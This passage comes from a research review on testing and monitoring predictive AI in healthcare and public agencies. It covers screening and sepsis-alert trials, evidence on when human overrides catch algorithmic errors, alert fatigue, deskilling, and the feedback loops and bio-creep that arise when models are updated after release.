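This evidence would have been hard to get from ordinary monitoring. A screening programme that switched to AI would have had to wait two years to count its interval cancers, and would have had no comparison group from the same years. A rate of 1.55 could then have reflected either better screening or fewer cancers.

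The trial also protected its participants while it ran. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. This analysis would have revealed a large drop in detection years before the final result.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes AI that was already part of routine screening in Germany by January 2025, a year before Gommers and colleagues published their result.

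### Sepsis alerts and mortality

Few studies of sepsis alerts measure patients' outcomes. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning alerts, only three of which examined what happened when hospitals used the alerts. In one of the three, a randomised trial in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with the alert, compared with about 60% without it.

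*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* describes a larger trial that examined deaths. The sepsis alert first ran silently on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The researchers randomly divided the wards into nine groups of five, and every two months staff in another group began to see the alerts. In this stepped-wedge design, every ward eventually gets the system, and the wards where it is still silent serve as the comparison group.

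Fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when staff could see electronic sepsis alerts, according to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024). Staff were more likely to order lactate tests and intravenous fluids for patients with an alert, which could explain the lower mortality.

The alert used a simple bedside score rather than machine learning. Prompting staff to look at a patient can apparently save lives even if the prediction is crude, so Epic's claim that its weak first model helped patients at some hospitals could be true. But the trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and more wards had visible alerts in the later months, so the researchers had to separate the effect of the alerts from changes in patients and care during the pandemic.

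Without random assignment, it is harder to tell whether the alert caused the improvement. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites a study of TREWS, another sepsis alert, in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians responded within three hours. Clinicians who respond quickly may also work on better-staffed wards, where patients would do better even without the alert.

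COMPOSER's estimated benefit of 1.9 points is also uncertain. Boussina and colleagues forecast that mortality without the alert would have been between 9.8% and 13.0% (95% interval), so the benefit could be anywhere from 0.3 to 3.5 points, even if their forecasting method is sound.

### How far a trial's result carries

Trials are slow to produce published results. Agweyu and colleagues published about 11 months after their last patient enrolled. The delay was about three years for MASAI, including two years of follow-up, and more than three years for the Saudi trial. Such delays matter little for a simple bedside score, but they matter more for language models, which developers replace much faster. In July 2025, Korom and colleagues described o3 as OpenAI's most capable model for health. Bean and colleagues published their results for GPT-4o seven months later. Agweyu and colleagues say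 that their results should count as a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what the technology can do.

Some findings should still apply after the model is replaced. For example, people may still leave out symptoms when they talk to a newer chatbot, although one that asks better questions could get them to mention more. An experiment like Bean and colleagues' is cheap enough to repeat before each major release because it needs no patients or follow-up, but a trial large enough to detect a small change in treatment failures costs too much to repeat that often.

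The choice of sites also limits how widely the results apply. Penda had years of experience with electronic decision support and could measure how each clinician responded to alerts. A clinic that installed the same software without coaching might improve only as little as Penda did in its first month. Sweden's result applies most directly to programmes in which two radiologists already read every image.

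These trials strengthen the case for testing with users before release, because exam questions and simulated patients did not predict how badly people would do with chatbots. Penda's experience also supports monitoring what users do with the advice. If a trial of more than 9,000 patients couldn't detect a small change in patients' outcomes, a single clinic couldn't either, but it could see within weeks that clinicians were leaving red alerts unresolved. Unresolved alerts are an imperfect measure, because a clinician may be able to clear one by writing a fuller note without changing the treatment.

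An organisation that can run a tool silently for some clinicians can also keep testing it after release. For each major update, it could show the new version's advice to a random half of its clinicians and the old version's advice to the rest. This would allow a fair comparison of how clinicians respond and what they prescribe, but in most clinics serious harm is too rare to compare.

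## Experiments and field studies of users overriding advice

Overriding protects people only if users can tell wrong advice from good advice. Rejecting wrong advice prevents it from doing harm, but users also reject good advice, as the clinical officers in Nairobi did when they ignored red alerts that experts considered sound.

### When overriding reduces errors

Suppose that a share w of a system's advice is wrong, and that users reject wrong advice with probability a and right advice with probability b. If each decision has only two options, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right decision, and rejecting right advice always gives the wrong one. The share of wrong decisions is then

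w(1 − a) + (1 − w)b.

If users followed every recommendation, the share would be w. Overriding therefore reduces errors only if

a / b > (1 − w) / w.

Overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are correct. When most advice is right, this requires users to reject wrong advice at a higher rate than right advice, and usually a much higher one. If 10% of the advice is wrong, the rate must be more than nine times as high.

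The override rate doesn't show whether users meet this condition. In the invented example below, three clinics each receive 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and each clinic overrides 100 recommendations.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B | Clinic C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 80 | 50 | 10 |
| Right advice overridden | 20 | 50 | 90 |
| Wrong decisions if staff never override | 100 | 100 | 100 |
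| Wrong decisions after overrides | 40 | 100 | 180 |

Clinic A prevents most of the errors, Clinic B would do just as well by following every recommendation, and Clinic C does no better than it would by rejecting advice at random.

The example treats all errors as equally harmful. If a system fails to flag a patient with sepsis, the patient could die if the nurse follows it, while an unnecessary examination takes a few minutes. So a nurse should examine a patient who looks ill but whom the system has not flagged, even if most such examinations find nothing.

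The condition also implies that the more accurate a system is, the harder it is for users to improve on it by overriding its advice. If better testing before release cuts the share of wrong advice from 10% to 2%, users must be more than 49 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice for their overrides to reduce errors.

### The child-welfare scoring error

The clearest evidence that users can correct a faulty system comes from Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline. After releasing its screening score in 2016, the county discovered that some database queries were wrongly returning zeros, for example for a family's past contact with child welfare. Some of the scores that screeners saw were therefore too low or too high, although most were right or nearly right.

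De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores screeners saw with those the model should have given, using referrals up to December 2017. When the score shown was between 11 and 15 out of 20, screeners sent almost 60% of families for investigation if that score was too low, and about 30% otherwise. Among the families investigated, more than half of those whose score was too low then had a case opened, compared with 15% of the others. The screeners had apparently recognised many of the families at higher risk.

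Screeners also resisted some scores that were too high. They needed a supervisor's approval to close a referral the system had flagged as high-risk. Screeners sent 66% of all flagged referrals for investigation, but only 57% of those the system had flagged by mistake.

This second result is weak because a later analysis by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, included only 41 mistaken flags. With so few cases, a rate of 57% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so chance could explain the difference. The later analysis also found signs that mistaken flags influenced screeners, who seemed more likely to investigate these referrals than similar ones without a flag. Investigators were also less likely to offer these families services. Both findings can be true, because screeners can doubt mistaken flags more than correct ones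 and still follow too many of them.

The evidence about scores that were too low is stronger, but the errors weren't random. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict them from a family's records. Families whose displayed score was too low had 1.7 times the odds of an investigation compared with families who had the same correct score. Once investigated, they had about 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened. They were therefore probably at higher risk than even the correct score indicated, and screeners may have responded to what the caller said without suspecting a software error.

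De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the screeners succeeded. The screeners could still look up the correct records, and they had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. They also did not see a list of the factors behind the score. Such a list might have exposed the zeros, but it might also have discouraged screeners from opening the original records.

The screeners' overrides protected individual children and so limited the harm, but they did not fix the faulty database queries. A silent trial comparing live inputs with the original records could have revealed the fault before release, and monitoring the inputs could have revealed it soon afterwards.

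### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Experimenters can plant errors in a system's advice and count how many of them users catch. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct in order to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

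| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The planted error rate of 30% is probably higher than a hospital would accept from a real product. Radiologists might be even less alert to errors if they rarely saw them, although they might also be more careful with real patients.

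Explanations might help users spot a bad recommendation. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read written cases of patients with breathing failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it. They first worked without AI, then received predictions from an ordinary model for three cases and from a systematically biased one for three others. Half also saw images showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

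| | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, without explanations | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may not have helped at all. Some should have revealed the bias. For example, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they showed that for patients over 80 the model relied on low bone density, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

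These results roughly indicate how much bad advice would cancel the benefit of good advice. If a share x of cases were like those with biased predictions, the average change without explanations would be 2.9(1 − x) − 11.3x, which is zero when x is about 20%. With explanations, the break-even share is about 33%. Both figures are uncertain. A hospital that rarely saw biased predictions could still do serious harm if those predictions all concerned the same group of patients.

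Language models give their reasons in fluent prose, which could make their mistakes harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to receive either a language model's ordinary advice or advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI, but those who received the flawed advice scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. Because both groups had AI advice, the experiment can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

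The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy below what they achieved unaided. The review also reports that people defer to AI more when its answer is harder to check. This fits the evidence from Allegheny County, where screeners could check the records themselves.

Members of the public may be no better than professionals at catching errors. In Bean and colleagues' trial, participants were only slightly better than chance at identifying which of a chatbot's suggestions were relevant.

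An organisation could run such an experiment before release, using past cases and planted errors, to estimate both a and b. These estimates might not hold once users are under time pressure or have grown used to the system.

### When people reject good advice

Judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial often see an algorithm's risk score and recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured whether judges in a large US city made better decisions than such an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. The law there required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested for another crime before the case ended.

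Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

Judges detained some defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and the researchers didn't know how these defendants would have behaved if released. The courts assigned cases to judges almost at random, so judges saw similar defendants, but they released different shares of them. The researchers compared misconduct across these judges to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved. Without this step, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

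In one study, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen which cases to override at random. On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, much like the clinics in the invented example. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after a different defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime.

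These results don't show how judges would handle a badly calibrated tool. The city had developed its tool on local defendants and updated it several times, so the judges were trying to improve on a system that already suited the local population. Their overrides might have done more good if the tool had come from another city and been badly calibrated for local defendants.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have rejected correct answers, but others may have asked the model poor questions, so the trial doesn't isolate the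 effect of overriding advice.

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed recordings of caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, discussing 207 reports of maltreatment. The county randomly chose which teams could see a risk score, and those teams looked at it only after an initial discussion. A high score changed their decision in just two cases.

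The caseworkers accepted the score without question when it agreed with what they had already decided. When it disagreed, they usually dismissed it, often by saying that it relied too heavily on a family's past. Some objections were reasonable, because the score didn't use the new report and couldn't reflect a recent injury. Others were mistaken, because caseworkers assumed that a parent's criminal record raised the score when the model didn't use criminal records.

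Deciding before seeing the score guards against automation bias, because a wrong score has little influence on caseworkers who have already made up their minds. But the score can then correct few of their mistakes. Deciding first also doesn't help when the caseworkers and the model make the same mistake, because the caseworkers never questioned a score that agreed with them.

### Pressure to follow the recommendation

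Users may also follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a period when bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation for lenient bail raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright thinks the recommendations may have changed how risky certain decisions were for judges. This could happen if judges who follow a recommendation can later share the blame with the tool.

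Public scrutiny can have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) report that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Following the tool more closely hardly changed defendants' misconduct, and the judges' decisions returned to normal soon after the vote.

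When users override a bad recommendation, their supervisors can reverse the override. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a tool that advised US immigration officers whether to detain people or release them. In June 2017, the tool stopped recommending release, so it recommended detention far more often. Officers became only slightly more likely to override that advice, and supervisors became more likely to overrule the officers' decisions to release people.

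### Alert fatigue

Even a wrong alert takes up the user's attention. Users who receive many irrelevant alerts may start dismissing alerts without reading them, which is known as alert fatigue. They then reject more correct alerts as well as more wrong ones.

In the first section's worked example, at 2% prevalence, the alert fired for 160 of the 200 sick patients. If tired nurses dismiss half of the alerts unread, they respond to only 80 of those patients. The nurses and the alert together then have a sensitivity of 40%, though a test of the alert alone would still measure 80%.

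Raising the threshold could help even though the model would miss more patients. If the new threshold lowers sensitivity to 70% but cuts false alerts enough that nurses read 90% of them all, they will respond to 63% of sick patients. The hospital can find out how many alerts nurses will read only by showing them the alerts.

Most research on overrides in hospitals concerns warnings about prescriptions, such as those for allergies or dangerous drug combinations. These warnings usually come from fixed rules rather than machine learning, but clinicians see them in the same record systems as machine-learning advice. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of those overrides appropriate.

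The share of overrides that are appropriate varies with the kind of alert. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians overrode 53% of about 157,000 alerts, and that about 53% of the overrides were appropriate. Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney-function alerts at almost the same rate (77% and 78%), but 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with 12% of the kidney overrides.

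By the condition at the start of this section, an average of 53% is barely above the break-even point of one half. The average is misleading, however. The hospital could remove many of its allergy alerts with little risk, while clinicians should have followed most of the kidney alerts they dismissed. (A reviewer's verdict on an override also doesn't establish whether the patient came to harm.)

### Loss of skill

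Users can correct a system only while they can still do the task without it. The Allegheny screeners had worked without a score before the tool was released, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners hired afterwards would do as well.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined whether experienced doctors lose skill after they start using AI. Four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel during a colonoscopy, but their doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after.

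If the fall reflects a loss of skill, the loss is large. But the study compares two periods that may have differed in other ways. Later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. In the later period, doctors who used the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also lower than their earlier rate without it. Unless the AI was useless or harmful, something else probably lowered detection in both groups. This could have been a change in patients, or a general loss of skill that the AI only partly offset.

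Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when they expected the AI to help, which might be quicker to reverse than a loss of skill. A trial could distinguish between these explanations by giving the AI to some doctors, chosen at random, for a year and then testing all the doctors in the trial without it.

A short validation study before release can't measure how much skill staff lose over years of using the system. An organisation could monitor this by having staff handle a random sample of cases without the system, which would also show how often their unaided decisions differ from its advice. But if the system is good, patients whose cases are in the sample may receive worse care.

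### Green's critique of oversight rules

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to supervise them. Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. One of Green's two objections is that people generally cannot do the job these policies give them, because they follow bad advice and reject good advice.

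The second objection is that the policies can legitimise faulty systems. If a law allows an agency to use a doubtful algorithm provided an official makes the final decision, the agency can present that official as a safeguard without checking whether the official ever catches a mistake. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official, who had little chance of noticing the fault. Green would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its form of oversight works, with public review before adoption.

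The studies of judges and clinicians support the first objection, but the Allegheny study is evidence that it isn't always true. People with access to independent information can catch some serious errors. Results also vary between people, so an agency might improve oversight by choosing or training its overseers more carefully. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to consider defendants' finances when they set bail, but they don't test whether such training would work.

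Another reply is that removing the person could be worse. The nurses in Michigan noticed the surge in sepsis alerts in 2020 without any special monitoring, and a fully automatic system might have carried on. This is a good argument for keeping people involved, but it doesn't rebut Green's second objection, because an agency can keep its human decision-makers and still refuse to count them as a safeguard until it has measured how many errors they catch.

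Green's proposal would in effect require validating the person who supervises the algorithm, as well as the algorithm itself, before release. This would be hard to do for rare errors. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, an agency would have to plant errors or review many thousands of decisions to learn how often officials notice them. An agency could reasonably start with planted errors and continue testing after release, but it should rely less on overrides until it has the results.

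### Override logs as a warning signal

An override log records when users departed from the advice and, in some systems, why. Staff can check it without waiting for outcomes. A sudden rise in overrides at one site could be a sign of a broken data feed or of a group of patients for whom the model works poorly.

In Allegheny County, screeners investigated around 30% of the families with the lowest displayed scores. Some of these families would have deserved an investigation even if their scores had been correct, because the score doesn't include what the caller says. But if staff had recalculated these families' scores by hand, they would probably have found the false zeros. Individual overrides are useful as a list of cases to inspect, even when the overall override rate is hard to interpret.

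An advisory system can change seriously while its override rate stays nearly steady. At the immigration agency, officers overrode detention advice only slightly more often after the tool stopped recommending release, so anyone monitoring only that rate could have missed the change. Counting the tool's recommendations would have revealed it immediately. The override rate can also change while the system stays the same, as it did when judges facing an election more often followed advice to detain.

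A log showing that users agreed with the advice doesn't prove that the advice influenced them. In Douglas County, caseworkers had usually made up their minds before seeing the score, but a log of final decisions would still have counted every match as agreement. Recording the user's decision both before and after the advice appears would show whether the advice changed it, but would add a step to every case.

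The reasons users enter for overriding advice can also mislead. In workshops that Rao and colleagues organised, participants warned that people tend to ignore pop-up requests for feedback, and that those who respond are mostly unhappy. A busy clinician may also pick whichever reason closes the window fastest.

Developers should be careful about treating overrides as corrections when they retrain a model. If the city in the bail study had trained its algorithm to copy the judges' overrides, the algorithm would have learned the mistakes of the 90% along with the insight of the 10%. Later outcomes could not have corrected all of these mistakes, because no one can observe whether a detained defendant would have been safe to release.

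To find out whether overriding protects people, an organisation also has to review cases in which users followed the advice, because a review limited to overrides would miss the wrong decisions among them. In the three-clinic example, a random sample of 100 such cases would contain about two wrong decisions at Clinic A, six at Clinic B and ten at Clinic C.

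## Simulations and replays of updating a model after release

An override corrects one decision but doesn't change the model. Preventing the same mistake from recurring requires updating the model, which can introduce new mistakes. Most evidence on updating comes from replays, in which researchers run several updating policies on past records, and from simulations, in which they also make assumptions about how clinicians and patients would have responded.

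### The main kinds of update

The smallest update is recalibration, which keeps the model and adjusts its output. If p is the original predicted risk, the new prediction p′ comes from

logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p),

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p). Shifting the intercept a multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Changing the slope b spreads the predictions out or pulls them together, and a model needs a slope below 1 if its high predictions are too high and its low ones too low.

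In the first section's example, prevalence fell from 5% to 2%, so the odds fell to 0.39 times their old value. The right correction for that fall is a = ln 0.39, or about −0.95, with b = 1. The last row of the table shows a correction for a different model, whose predictions are too extreme.

| Original prediction | 1% | 5% | 30% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept shifted (a = −0.95, b = 1) | 0.4% | 2% | 14% | 61% |
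| Intercept and slope changed (a = −1.47, b = 0.5) | 2.3% | 5% | 13% | 31% |

Neither correction changes the order of the patients, so the AUC stays the same. Recalibration couldn't have fixed Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan, which ranked patients badly. But it can change who triggers an alert. If a hospital sets its alert threshold at a predicted risk of 20%, a patient whose prediction drops from 30% to 14% no longer triggers one.

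Refitting goes further by re-estimating how much weight the model gives each input. Developers can also replace the model altogether, as Epic did in 2022. *Learning from drops*, a paper on AI in cancer testing, advises recalibration when a model still ranks patients well but its predicted risks are consistently too high or too low, and refitting when the relation between inputs and outcome has changed substantially. According to the review *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, building a new model from scratch wastes the findings of earlier studies and, if the dataset is small, can produce a model that performs poorly elsewhere.

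### Replays of updating policies

In *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019) developed a statistical test to find the smallest sufficient update. It weighs each candidate update's accuracy against its complexity and allows for the uncertainty from having few recent patients.

In simulated data, the test generally selected no update when nothing had changed, at most a modest recalibration when the mix of patients had changed, a new intercept when the outcome had become more or less common, and refitting when the relation between inputs and outcome had changed. For two models from US veterans' hospitals, it sometimes selected a simpler update than later results would have justified, because there were few recent patients in the data.

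The same group then replayed three policies in *Comparison of Prediction Model Performance Updating Protocols* (2020): never updating, refitting every year and following the test. Following the test mostly meant recalibrating occasionally, and it gave better-calibrated predictions than either alternative. Logistic regression, random forests and neural networks needed different updates at different times, so a hospital with several models shouldn't update them all on one timetable.

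Frequent retraining may add little. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* took a model trained on 2016 and 2017 data to predict which emergency patients a hospital will admit, and replayed its use from 2018 to 2023. The average AUC was 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* ran a similar replay for children and found that the main problem with an unchanged model was calibration. Its calibration intercept was 0.321, compared with 0.034 for weekly retraining and an ideal of 0. An intercept of 0.321 means the predicted odds of admission are off by a factor of about 1.4.

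Hospitals know within hours whether they admitted a patient, so they can retrain an admissions model on very recent data. Survival models are harder to keep current, but in a ten-year replay by Tanner (2024), a model of five-year survival in cystic fibrosis performed better with either proactive or reactive updates than with none.

Updating a model also requires choosing how far back the data should go. A short window reflects recent changes but includes few patients. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* used the latest 2,000 patients for models of COVID-19, a disease whose treatment and patients changed quickly.

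An automatic policy can also retrain a model when its data haven't changed over time. *ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025) used agents built on a language model to monitor 18 image classifiers and retrain any whose performance fell by more than 5% on at least one measure. The agents retrained eight, but only two of these used images that the researchers had divided by date. For the other six, the "new" images were a random portion of the same dataset, so the passage of time can't explain the decline. One of the six, a classifier for COVID-19 scans, went from recognising 92% of one class to 17.5%. Retraining probably helped that classifier, but a hospital that treats every such gap as drift will misidentify the cause and may update models that were working.

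All replays assume that patients' records would have been the same with a different model. This assumption is plausible for a forecast of bed numbers that no doctor sees, but not for an alert that leads to treatment.

### How a useful alert comes to look inaccurate

Treatment confounding makes a correct alert look like a false alarm, because a clinician treats the flagged patient and the illness never develops.

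Suppose the alert from the first section, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, predicts an illness that 500 of 10,000 patients will develop without early treatment. Suppose also that treatment prevents the illness in half of the patients with correct alerts.

| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Treatment prevents half of the flagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, became ill | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged, stayed well | 950 | 1,150 |
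| Not flagged, became ill | 100 | 100 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 30% | 15% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The model's predictive value seems to have halved, even though the model hasn't changed and has helped to prevent 200 illnesses. In general, if treatment prevents a share e of the correctly predicted cases, the apparent predictive value is the true one multiplied by (1 − e), so it falls to zero if treatment prevents them all.

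Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the more a model and the treatment it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade, and that refitting may not be the best response. Van Calster and colleagues also warn that a model's predictions may become inaccurate once it leads to effective treatment, because its developers built it on data from patients who hadn't received that treatment.

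Patients without alerts provide a partial check on whether sensitivity really dropped. In the example, 100 of them become ill in each column, but about 165 would have if sensitivity had fallen to 67%. The check works only if alerts don't affect the care of patients without them, and a busy nurse might well look in less often on someone the system hasn't flagged.

### Retraining on records the model has changed

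Suppose the hospital retrains the model because of the apparent decline. In the recent records, 15% of flagged patients became ill, so the new model predicts a 15% risk for similar patients. If the hospital's threshold is 20%, the alert stops firing for them. Clinicians then stop treating them early, and the share who become ill returns to 30%.

Testing the new model on recent records wouldn't prevent this. The test would favour the new model, even though it is worse, because its prediction of 15% matches those records exactly, while the old model's 30% looks twice as high as it should be.

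Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, simulated updating models after release, using 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. At a fixed sensitivity of 90%, a model predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining.

In the study's preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid and colleagues divided the records into ten periods, trained a model on one and simulated using it in the next. For a share of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted, they changed the recorded outcome from death to survival, as if treatment had worked. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process. Even when treatment saved only 5% of these patients, specificity in the Boston data fell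 from 0.44 to 0.27 after one retraining, which means that false alarms would rise from 560 to 730 per 1,000 patients who would survive. Performance then roughly levelled off.

That loss is surprisingly large for so few prevented deaths, and another assumption may explain part of it. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that 1% of patients whom the model correctly classified as safe would die because staff neglected them. If about 10% of patients die, the simulation changes roughly 4.5 outcomes per 1,000 patients from death to survival and 4 from survival to death. Unexpected deaths among patients who look healthy reduce specificity especially sharply, because a model that must catch 90% of deaths then has to flag many more healthy-looking patients. The loss might be much smaller in hospitals where staff keep checking unflagged patients.

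Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a feedback loop. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may offer palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The false alarm is then recorded as a correct prediction, and retraining on those records leads the model to make more false alarms.

Adam and colleagues simulated updating a model with data on 31,269 intensive-care patients from the same Boston hospital, assuming at first that doctors always believed its predictions. A model that began with a false positive rate of 20% raised more false alarms with each update, while its AUC hardly changed. In a separate year-by-year replay of the data, regular updating worked better than leaving the model unchanged when predictions had no effect on patients, but worse when the feedback loop was present.

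Refitting on all past data, including records from before the model's release, slowed the growth in false alarms. Refitting on only the latest year was one of the worst updating methods, although earlier researchers had recommended it for the same hospital because it adapted fastest to a new record system. The damage was also much smaller when doctors were sceptical of the predictions. Complete trust is an extreme assumption, so the simulation is better evidence that the loop can occur than of how fast it runs in practice.

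*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives an example in which a hospital rule, rather than trust in the model, links the prediction to treatment. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient doesn't get it. The patient dies, and retraining the model on that outcome further lowers the predicted survival of similar patients.

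Monitoring the model's accuracy would mislead the hospital in both kinds of loop. If treatment prevents the outcome that a good model predicted, the model looks inaccurate. A bad model looks accurate when its own prediction causes the outcome.

### Remedies for treatment confounding

The most reliable remedy is to hide the advice for a random group of patients and score the model on them. If the hospital in the example did this for 10% of its patients, the model would produce about 135 hidden alerts, 40 of them correct. The estimated predictive value would be 30%, give or take 8 percentage points, which is precise enough to rule out the misleading 15%. But about 20 people whom the alerts would have protected would become ill. A hospital could limit this harm by hiding the advice only for a short period before deciding whether to retrain.

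A hospital can avoid withholding alerts or treatment by measuring the outcome before treatment begins. For example, a blood sample taken when the alert fires can show whether an infection is already present. The hospital would also need samples from some patients without alerts to estimate how many infections the model misses. This method works for models that detect an existing condition, but not for models that predict death or deterioration, because no test on the day of the alert can show what would have happened without treatment.

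Causal adjustment tries to estimate patients' risk without treatment by comparing treated patients with similar patients who went untreated. Lenert and colleagues recommend modelling the outcome and the treatment together. The comparison is fair only if the records include whatever led clinicians to treat one patient and not another. If nurses leave a flagged patient untreated because he looks well, and nobody records that, the estimate of untreated risk will be too low. If clinicians treat every flagged patient, there are no similar untreated patients to compare them with.

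Vaid and colleagues tried two simpler fixes. They either dropped patients whose care the model had influenced or added a marker identifying them. In the retraining simulation, both fixes mostly restored the area under the precision–recall curve, which focuses on how well the model picks out the patients who die. Neither restored the lost specificity. In their 2023 paper, they conclude that no updating method seems to work in every situation.

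A hospital can drop or mark these patients only if it knows whose care a prediction influenced. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges hospitals to start recording this promptly. They can't easily reconstruct this information years later, when they want to train the next model.

### Bio-creep

Even with perfectly reliable outcomes, a series of reasonable updates can make a model worse. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) calls this bio-creep, a term from drug trials. If each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last, a sequence of approvals can end with a drug much worse than the first.

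Feng and colleagues count an update as acceptable if it improves either sensitivity or specificity and doesn't lower the other by more than a set margin, here 5 percentage points. One update might lower sensitivity by 2.5 points and raise specificity by 1.25, and the next might raise sensitivity by 1.25 and lower specificity by 2.5. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points. After eight updates alternating in this way, both measures are 5 points lower than at the start.

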